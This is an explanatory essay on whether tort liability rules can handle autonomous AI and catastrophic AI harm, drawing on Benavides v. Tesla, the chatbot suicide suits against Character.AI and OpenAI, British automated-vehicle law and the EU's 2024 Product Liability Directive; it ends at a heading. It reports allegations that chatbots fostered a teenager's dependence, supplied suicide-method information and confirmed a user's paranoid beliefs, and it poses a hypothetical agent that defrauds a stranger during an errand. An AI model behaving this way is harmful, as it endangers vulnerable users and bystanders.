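# Will liability rules written for today's AI hold for autonomous systems and AGI-scale harm?

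## How liability law works and what it needs in order to work

Liability law determines who pays when a person, a company or a company's product injures someone. Courts and legislatures developed its current rules for cases involving products, drivers and, lately, chatbots, in which the victim is identifiable and the defendant can usually pay. The question is whether those rules still work when an AI system acts on its own, and whether they can work at all when the harm exceeds what any company could pay or any court could award.

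### What tort law is for

Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, which lets an injured person (the claimant) make whoever wrongfully caused the injury (the defendant) pay for it. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges developed many of its principles case by case. Its two main purposes are to compensate victims for their losses and to deter people from causing harm by giving them reason to expect they will have to pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, adds punishment as a third purpose.

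Economists justify liability mainly as a deterrent. Steven Shavell, a Harvard scholar whose models underlie much of this field, notes in his encyclopedia entry *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that ordinary insurance compensates victims far more cheaply than lawsuits do. Several estimates put legal and other administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If compensation were the only aim, society would do better to replace lawsuits with insurance. The case for liability therefore rests heavily on how it affects the care people take to prevent accidents.

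### Four routes to liability

The most common route is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at a phone is negligent. The claimant has to prove that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, that the injury is of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was reasonably direct. Defendants are usually liable only for injuries they could have anticipated.

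Under strict liability, the defendant pays even after taking reasonable care. Shavell gives the example of explosives. If a demolition firm's blast cracks a neighbour's wall, the firm pays, however carefully it laid the charges. American courts apply this rule mainly to activities they regard as abnormally dangerous, and scholars disagree about whether building advanced AI should count as abnormally dangerous.

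Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. Someone scalded when the handle snaps off a new kettle must show that the kettle was defective when the shop sold it and that the defect caused the burn, but not that anyone was careless. Courts have justified this partly by reasoning that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than its customer can.

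The last route, vicarious liability, makes one party pay for another's wrong. If a delivery driver negligently hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the driver's employer is liable too. The employer is ordinarily not liable if the crash happens while the driver is using the van for a personal trip on a day off, because that trip is outside the job.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that, of these routes, only ordinary negligence clearly applies to developers, the companies that build AI models, under existing American law. No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, so it is uncertain whether product liability applies. Vicarious liability requires a wrong committed by someone else, and an AI system is not a legal person that can commit one. Some scholars would extend vicarious liability by analogy, so that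 a company pays whenever its system does something that would be a tort if a human had done it.

A claimant who wins by any of these routes can recover compensatory damages, which make good the loss: $3,000 for $3,000 of damage to property, in the Congressional Research Service's illustration. They can also cover things without a price, such as pain. Punitive damages come on top of the claimant's loss, to punish or deter. Courts reserve them for egregious conduct, and constitutional and statutory limits can restrict their size. (One proposal would use them to charge AI companies for risks that have not yet led to disaster.)

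### How the prospect of paying produces care

In Shavell's basic model, a company spends *x* on care, an accident happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as spending rises, and the accident causes harm *h* if it happens. The best level of care for society, *x\**, minimizes the total, *x + p(x)h*.

Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and also pays *h* whenever an accident occurs. Its expected costs therefore equal society's, so it chooses *x\**. Under a negligence rule, if courts treat *x\** as reasonable care, the company must pay for accidents only if it spends less than that. Spending more would give it no further protection, so it again chooses *x\**.

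Under strict liability, a judge needs to determine only what harm occurred and who caused it, while under negligence the judge must also determine how much care was reasonable and how much the defendant took. In this model, negligence also gives a careful company too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity it does, because the company pays nothing for accidents that happen despite its care.

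### The five conditions

Both results assume that someone sues, that the claim succeeds when it should, and that the defendant then pays *h* in full. Spelled out, liability needs five things:

1. A defendant within reach. The claimant must be able to identify someone responsible and bring them before a court. A polluter whose discharge nobody can trace has little to fear from a lawsuit.
2. A harm the law compensates. Courts readily award damages for bodily injury and damaged property. They are much more reluctant in negligence cases about lost money alone, which lawyers call pure economic loss, or about emotional distress alone.
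3. Provable fault or defect, and cause. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the claimant must still show that the defendant caused the loss.
4. Money to pay. The defendant's assets and insurance together have to come close to the size of the harm.
5. A court and claimants still there afterwards. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, points out that nobody can bring a lawsuit after human extinction.

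Part of this list goes back to Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, which compared lawsuits with safety rules that a public authority sets in advance. His choice between them depended on four considerations: whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical tort, while many activities that threaten health or the environment call for direct regulation. His four considerations do not include whether courts and claimants would survive the harm, which ordinary accidents do not put in doubt.

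### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. The term sometimes means a person with no assets at all, but Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applied it to anyone who could not pay in full, including large companies. He pointed out that, before any harm occurs, a person with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 liability than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

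Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion harm. The expected harm (probability times loss) is $1 billion. The company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is at most a thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million. Now suppose a $200 million precaution would remove the risk entirely. Society would gain a net $800 million from the precaution, but the company would lose a net $150 million, so it will decline if it considers only its own finances. The company would need assets of at least $200 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

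In the notation above, a company with assets *y* smaller than *h* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead of *x + p(x)h*. It stops adding care when another dollar would save it less than a dollar, although that dollar would still save other people much more. Shavell found that such companies take too little care and also enter activities they should stay out of. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because most of those losses would fall on others.

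He also found that this is somewhat less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability. Extra care only lowers the chance of having to pay under strict liability, whereas reasonable care removes liability altogether under negligence, so the same spending brings a bigger reward. Ramakrishnan applies the point to AI using the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. He gives the costs and risks of three safety regimes, and the expected sums follow from those figures.

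| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected payment under strict liability | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

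Society would want the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the developer picks the basic one, at an expected cost of $60 million. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, a negligence rule leads the developer to choose that regime instead, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to favour the comprehensive regime as well, but the incentive is too weak for a company that counts only expected costs. Meeting that standard would cost $200 million, while a developer that keeps the basic regime and accepts that it is negligent still faces only $60 million. Negligence therefore only partly solves the problem, and in the trillion-dollar example it has no effect, since no company would spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

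Even the modest advantage for negligence depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort but does not use up the injurer's money. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, Richard MacMinn (2002) showed that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. A court cannot award victims money that a company has already spent on precautions, so a company facing ruin loses less by spending it. Much of what AI developers do for safety costs money, so the theory alone does not settle which rule would make them more careful.

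The same arithmetic discourages people from buying insurance. If the person with $30,000 insures fully against the $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. A legal duty to insure overcomes that reluctance, but it improves care only if insurers can see how careful their customers are and price policies accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured company may take less care than an uninsured one that stands to lose everything it owns. Shavell also considered other remedies, including minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies, safety regulation and criminal penalties, and found a drawback in most of them. A minimum asset requirement, for instance, shuts out firms that could easily pay for the expected harm of their activity but not for the worst case.

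After a first disaster, a developer that owes more than it can pay has little left to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that it may take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to pay its debts, for example by speeding up in the race to build superhuman AI.

Mitja Kovač (2021) argues in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* that the judgment-proof problem is worse for AI that learns, adapts and makes decisions not entirely under human control. If such a system develops in ways its designers did not intend, he writes, the limited assets of the people and companies behind it may defeat both the deterrent and the insurance purposes of tort law. In the model, a company needs some idea of *p* and *h* to choose its level of care, and an insurer needs the same to set a premium. Neither can estimate them for a hazard nobody has thought of, and neither will have set money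 aside for it. Kovač concludes that the main remedy is safety regulation in advance, and he rejects making AI systems legal persons.

His argument holds only if both parts of its condition are met. Unforeseen conduct does not by itself make a defendant judgment-proof. If a delivery robot did something its makers never imagined and broke a shop window, they would still pay for the glass.

### Autonomy and scale

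Discussions of AI liability often conflate two changes. AI systems are doing more without human direction, and the harm they could cause is growing. Tort theory has a similar distinction. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe that scholars had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms. They propose using the first term for a defendant who never comes before a court and the second for one who does but cannot pay.

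When wrongdoers sometimes escape liability, courts can compensate by raising the damages for those they catch. If an injurer has a one in four chance of having to pay, Shavell's formula multiplies the award by four, so the expected payment again equals the harm. This remedy doesn't work for a defendant who could not have paid the original award.

AI systems have already become much more autonomous. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as using accounts and websites, with little human direction. Most of the recent ones run on general-purpose models, which learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task. In 2026, Ramakrishnan described agents working as programmers, research assistants and customer-service representatives, and cited a model from the developer Anthropic that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system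 and web browser. By the end of the year, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Greater autonomy strains the first three conditions: a defendant within reach, a harm the law compensates, and proof of causation and of either fault or a defect. In one of Ramakrishnan's hypotheticals, a user sends an agent online to buy party supplies, and along the way it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. The sum might be small enough for anyone to repay, but the stranger would still face legal obstacles to recovering it. Even if courts extended vicarious liability to AI agents, it would cover only acts within the scope of the agent's job, and this fraud fell outside it.

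The next condition is an obstacle to suing the developer for negligence, because the stranger has lost only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a leading New York case, a lender lost money by relying on a report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a client's finances. The court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence because they had no special relationship with the lender. Ramakrishnan thinks the same rule would protect a careless developer from liability to the victim of its agent's fraud, and that courts should change this.

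A claimant in a negligence case must also prove that some reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury. Weil expects this to be extremely difficult with systems whose behaviour is hard to predict or control. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic. He argues that egregious behaviour by a model is already strong evidence of carelessness, and that the claimant can probably find more in the developer's records. But he worries about the cost of that search, which lowers settlements and may deter some victims from suing.

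Greater scale makes the last two conditions harder to meet, that there is money to pay and that a court and claimants are still there afterwards. This can happen even when the AI has no autonomy. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a biological weapon, and a human makes every decision. The developer may be a famous company with a known address, the law plainly compensates for deaths, and investigators may be able to show that the developer left out an obvious safeguard. Even if the claimants won on every point, the money could run out after only a small fraction of them had been paid.

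More capable AI systems can cause larger losses. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. AGI-scale harm is harm from highly capable AI that is too large for any company or insurer to pay for, up to human extinction. Weil thinks it plausible that most of the expected harm from AI is in this range, where no court could enforce an award. Some of these disasters would leave people alive, in control and with working courts, but the losses would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed what any plausible insurance policy could cover. Others would leave nobody able to sue. If Weil is right, a company that paid in full for every harm within a court's power would still pay for less than half of the risk it creates, so it would still have reason to take too much risk.

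## Driver assistance, driverless cars and chatbots in court

Most lawsuits over AI systems so far have involved one or two victims and companies that could afford to pay them. These cases show how ordinary liability rules apply when software does part of what a person used to do. Courts are most familiar with road accidents, and when a car has driver assistance, they can blame the driver, the maker or both.

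### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot is a set of driver-assistance functions, chiefly cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead and steering that keeps the car in its lane. George McGee was using it in his Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. In it, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on which claims and experts a jury could hear.

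On that kind of road, the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode the speed restriction but left the steering function on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alert and did not brake. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

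McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the car industry's automation scale, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash.

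The claimants replied that Tesla's design had made such a lapse likely. In Florida, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The owner's manual reserved the steering function for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on county roads like this one. The claimants also criticized the system that monitored drivers' attention. In three months, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

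Judge Bloom left the question to the jury. Under Florida law, an injury can have several legal causes if each was substantial. McGee had also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case with a third-party victim. That helped the claimants, because Tesla could not say that Benavides Leon or Angulo had ignored a warning on the car's screen.

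On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had settled with the claimants separately, and in Florida each party at fault owes only its own share of compensatory damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The other figures below are calculated from the percentages and match the $129 million compensatory total that Michigan Public (2025) reported.

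| | Jury's total | Driver's share (67%) | Tesla's share (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | none | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $86.4 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla says it owes less even if the verdict stands. Before the trial, the parties agreed to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but they now disagree about which compensatory damages to count. Michigan Public reported that Tesla counts only its own $43 million, which would reduce its bill to $172 million. The claimants count the whole $129 million, which would put the limit at $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

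At the end of August 2025, Tesla (2025) filed a motion asking Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator throughout. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

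In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three trade associations argue that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three technologies that were not standard in 2019. One would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, another would have watched the driver with a camera, and the third would have braked for hazards outside the lane. They say manufacturers will leave out a safety feature if adding it obliges them to add several more.

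The objection is strongest for emergency braking. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. One of the claimants' experts conceded that he had never conclusively said the emergency brakes should have engaged. The objection is weaker for the other two technologies, which limit the use of Autopilot. A manufacturer that doesn't sell such a system doesn't need them, and General Motors had sold a Cadillac with both since 2017. A verdict resting on those two would serve roughly the purpose of liability by discouraging companies from selling driver assistance without safeguards against its obvious misuse.

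### The human who was supposed to be watching

The jury could assign McGee two-thirds of the fault only because ordinary traffic law and the limits of a Level 2 system gave him a duty to watch the road. His admissions made his negligence easy to prove, so the only hard question at trial was whether Tesla should share the blame.

If the same crash had happened in a car that could lawfully drive itself while its owner read a book, the owner would have breached no duty and would not owe the driver's $86.4 million share. The maker would owe the full $129 million in compensatory damages if the claimants proved a defect. If they failed, they would probably recover nothing.

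Proving the defect would also matter more, and it was already difficult in *Benavides*. One of the claimants' experts, Mary Cummings, could not say whether the emergency braking had failed by itself or whether Autopilot had suppressed it. The claimants described the systems as highly interdependent and said the complex algorithms running them made their relationship opaque. They got past this by focusing on design choices that anyone can understand, such as letting drivers use Autopilot on a road the manual ruled out. Much of their argument was that the design made the driver, McGee, complacent, so he stopped watching. Without a human driver, claimants would more often have to explain why the software itself failed.

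### Britain's insurers pay first

British motorists must insure against injuring other people, but a conventional policy pays a victim only when a driver is liable. Parliament closed this gap for self-driving cars before they were on sale, with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is directly liable to the victim. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. Someone sitting in the driver's seat can also claim.

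After paying, the insurer can recover its money from whoever would have been liable to the victim under ordinary law, such as the manufacturer. The dispute about software is then between two companies with engineers and lawyers, and the victim does not have to wait for the result. Insurers can still reduce a payment when the victim's carelessness contributed to the accident. They owe nothing to a person in charge of the car who was injured wholly because they carelessly let it drive itself when that was inappropriate. A policy can also exclude the losses of an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

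The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes the legal position of the person in the driver's seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. The government will authorise vehicles that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. While the self-driving system is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, so they are not fined if it speeds. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and a regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has its own duties.

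The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must stay fit to drive and must take over if the vehicle gives enough notice, and becomes responsible for the driving again when the notice period ends. The immunity is also limited to prosecution, and compensation still comes through the insurer under the 2018 Act.

The 2024 Act would not have excused McGee, because Autopilot needs constant supervision. His victims would probably still have fared better in Britain, because under English law each party at fault for the same injury normally owes the victim the whole amount, and compulsory motor insurance has no upper limit for death or injury. McGee's insurer would therefore have had to pay in full, though British awards are usually much smaller than American ones. The 2024 Act also creates an offence of marketing driver assistance in a way likely to make people think a car can drive itself. Before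 McGee bought his car, Tesla had run a commercial claiming that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", though there is no evidence that he saw it.

Little of the British scheme has operated yet. The insurer's liability has been law since April 2021, but it applied only to vehicles on an official list, which was still empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. The new authorisation system and the immunity that goes with it need detailed regulations. The government aims to complete the system in the second half of 2027.

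### Garcia and the question whether software is a product

In the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, a person read what the system wrote and then acted, whereas a car injures people directly. There is also no motor insurer to cover the loss. The claimants have relied mainly on negligence and product liability, and the product liability claims raise the question of whether software is a product.

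Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell became attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. He took his own life in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google.

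In May, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give a remedy. The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. Florida's Supreme Court took the state's leading rule on product liability from an influential summary of American tort law. The rule does not define a product and gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair.

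American courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products. They rejected claims over violent video games and the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* on that ground, even though the games were sold in boxes. Courts disagree about social media. A California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state held that certain functions of social media platforms were close enough to physical goods for a product claim. A Florida trial court had also treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product. The claimant, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea in it.

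Judge Anne Conway followed the Lyft decision. She held that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages, offering no way to report problems or filter out indecent content, and giving chatbots human mannerisms.

That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to the conversation itself, because a developer designs a chatbot largely by training it to produce certain kinds of text. A claim that the model encouraged a boy's dependence is about both its words and its design. The distinction should be easier to apply to AI agents, at least when they send money or delete files, because those acts don't obviously express an idea.

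The defendants also argued that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the whole suit because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Judge Conway allowed them to assert their users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She thought they had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech campaign group, calls her analysis cursory. If a higher court decided that such output was fully protected speech, many claims over harmful text could fail even with clear evidence of carelessness.

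The negligence claim faced a separate obstacle, because people ordinarily have no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of them, as a hospital does. Judge Conway found a duty under a broader Florida principle, which imposes one on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they can control. She reasoned that releasing the app to the public was such an activity. The principle isn't specific to chatbots, so claimants could also use it against developers of more autonomous systems.

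The judge also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had studied the dangers of the model Character.AI descended from, that Google had refused to release that model for safety reasons, and that it later supplied the computing power the startup depended on. If that is true, Google could be liable for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentionally causing Garcia emotional distress, because the company had not directed any conduct at her and she was not present when her son used the app.

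A federal trial judge made the decision at an early stage of the case, applying Florida law, and it does not bind the courts of Florida or any other state. The law firm Morrison Foerster therefore overstated its authority by heading a note on it *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The European Union has settled the point with a directive that expressly counts software as a product. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories of this kind may give claimants false hope, though he also thinks such suits could overwhelm the AI industry.

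No higher court will review this case, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not publish the terms. The settlement spared the families a trial and years of appeals and the companies a precedent.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. They claim that the model's design encouraged emotional dependence, that it gave him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing to release the model sooner. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm,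 but nobody intervened. In October they amended the suit to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about suicide.

OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 reply, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and it blamed his misuse of the product. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. This resembles Tesla's defence, which blamed an inattentive driver. But McGee was an adult who knew the rules of the road and had already received 23 strikeouts. A jury may be less willing to put two-thirds of the blame on a distressed teenager, particularly if the company could see his messages.

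Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that November. Four concerned the suicides of a 17-year-old and three adults. In the other three, users said ChatGPT had fed delusions or caused a mental breakdown. The cases involving adults are harder because age checks and parental controls would not have protected them.

In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed her son's paranoid beliefs, including that she was plotting against him. Like Benavides Leon, Adams was not the user and had not accepted any terms. But her son killed her deliberately, and courts often hold that someone else's crime breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. The estate must therefore show that OpenAI could have foreseen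 violence against a third person, as well as harm to the user.

While these suits were under way, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character Technologies stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s that November. Liability was probably part of the reason, but regulators, legislators and newspapers were pressing for the same changes, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

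### The cases against the five conditions

The plaintiffs in all of these cases could easily find a defendant, because Tesla, OpenAI and Google are large companies with known addresses and each product carried its maker's name. Suing the individuals behind a company is harder. Character Technologies' founders disputed the Florida court's jurisdiction over them, and Judge Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that question.

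Nearly all the claims are for death or serious injury, which the law readily compensates. The exceptions are Garcia's failed claim for her own distress and the claims of users who say that ChatGPT damaged their mental health. None of the cases is about financial loss alone, so none tests the rule that would protect a careless developer whose agent defrauded a stranger.

The main dispute has been over proof. The claimants have had unusually good evidence, because Tesla's cars log what their sensors detect and chatbot users leave transcripts, and in *Benavides* there was also a confession. Even so, one of Tesla's experienced opponents could not isolate the fault in the software. The chatbot claimants still have to show that a death would not have happened without the product. Garcia's case and those that settled with it ended before a jury could decide that question.

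Large corporate defendants could afford the damages. The $243 million awarded against Tesla was slightly less than its average daily revenue in 2024. But the jury also held McGee responsible for $86.4 million, which few individuals could pay, so even this ordinary road accident had a judgment-proof party. Character Technologies had raised $193 million in one funding round, less than the *Benavides* award, which helps explain why Garcia's lawyers worked to keep Google in the case.

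These sums cover harm to very few people. The Florida jury valued one death at $59 million. At that rate, 10,000 deaths would come to $590 billion, about six times Tesla's 2024 revenue. The courts were also never in danger, so these cases did not test the last condition.

The cases also involve little autonomy. Autopilot held a lane while a man pressed the accelerator, and the chatbots produced text that people then acted on. No case involved an AI system that chose how to carry out a task and injured a stranger in the process, with no human decision between its action and the harm.

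## The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive

Judge Conway had to use a rule whose only examples were physical objects to decide whether an app is a product. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union answered that question in advance in their *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Each of the 27 member states must pass its own law to implement the directive. On most points, no state may give victims more or less protection than the directive does.

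The directive imposes a form of strict liability, under which victims must prove damage, a defect and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Only its articles are binding. The numbered recitals in the preamble explain the articles and guide judges. The directive's strongest statement about unpredictable AI is in a recital, so it creates no rule of its own.

### Software as a product

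Article 4 defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it on a device or uses it over the internet. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a reader cannot use the directive to sue over the contents of an e-book. The directive leaves open whether a chatbot's answer is information or part of how the product works. A European judge with a case like Garcia's would therefore also have to separate the app's design from its words.

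The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model online is not liable under it, but a company that builds the model into something it sells is liable for the model's defects. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or collects users' personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Courts will have to decide how this applies to a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services.

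### Defects in a system that keeps learning

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Judges must consider the product's foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse. The recitals give the examples of a machine operator who stops concentrating and of the way children can be expected to behave. They add that a warning cannot make a defective product safe. This rule would make Tesla's and OpenAI's defences harder to argue, because each company relied on instructions or terms that the user had ignored.

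Judges must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, because the public can legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour in their software.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. They keep control for as long as they can supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers remains responsible for how the model changes.

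If learning changes an AI system's purpose or performance in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and makes the system more dangerous, the law generally treats the system as newly released on the day of the change. The ten-year period for bringing most claims then starts again. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later modification can also bring an older product under the new rules. Otherwise, models released before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 law.

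### Help with proof

A claimant who has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. Article 9 limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also order a company to present technical evidence in a form outsiders can understand. The disclosure duty is a large change in countries where litigants have traditionally seen few of their opponents' documents. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing law.

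Courts must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. Once a claimant has established a defect, courts must also presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

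Article 10(4) contains the presumption most useful against AI companies. It helps a claimant who, even after disclosure, faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely, and the court must presume it unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. The recitals mention machine learning and cases in which the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. In *Benavides*, the claimants' expert was uncertain why the car failed to brake. That uncertainty would have mattered less under Article 10(4), as long as the claimants could show that a defect was likely.

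This helps more in Europe than it would in the United States, because many European courts demand a high degree of probability, while US claimants in civil cases usually need to show only that something is more likely than not. But the directive leaves judges to decide case by case which difficulties are excessive. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive permits it.

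### Whom a victim can sue

The manufacturer of the product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component. If a software firm builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model and a flaw in the model makes the agent defective, the victim can recover the whole loss from either company, and the two can settle their shares afterwards. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the agent or from the software firm's instructions. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control, for example by retraining it, and then releases the result.

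When the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the goods may be liable, and a distributor or online platform may be liable if it fails to name a responsible business within a month. These rules suit physical goods better than online software, because a California company that sells access directly to Europeans may have no importer or warehouse. The victim could then sue only its authorised representative, if it has one, besides the company itself.

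Article 13 prevents courts from reducing a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the harm. Under the directive, Tesla would have owed all of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*, rather than a third, and could have tried to recover part from McGee. It would not have owed punitive damages, which the directive does not provide for.

The directive's list of liable parties does not include deployers. A business that only uses an AI agent is not its manufacturer, importer or distributor, so anyone who blames the business's instructions or supervision for harm has to rely on national law.

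### The defence for risks no one could have known of

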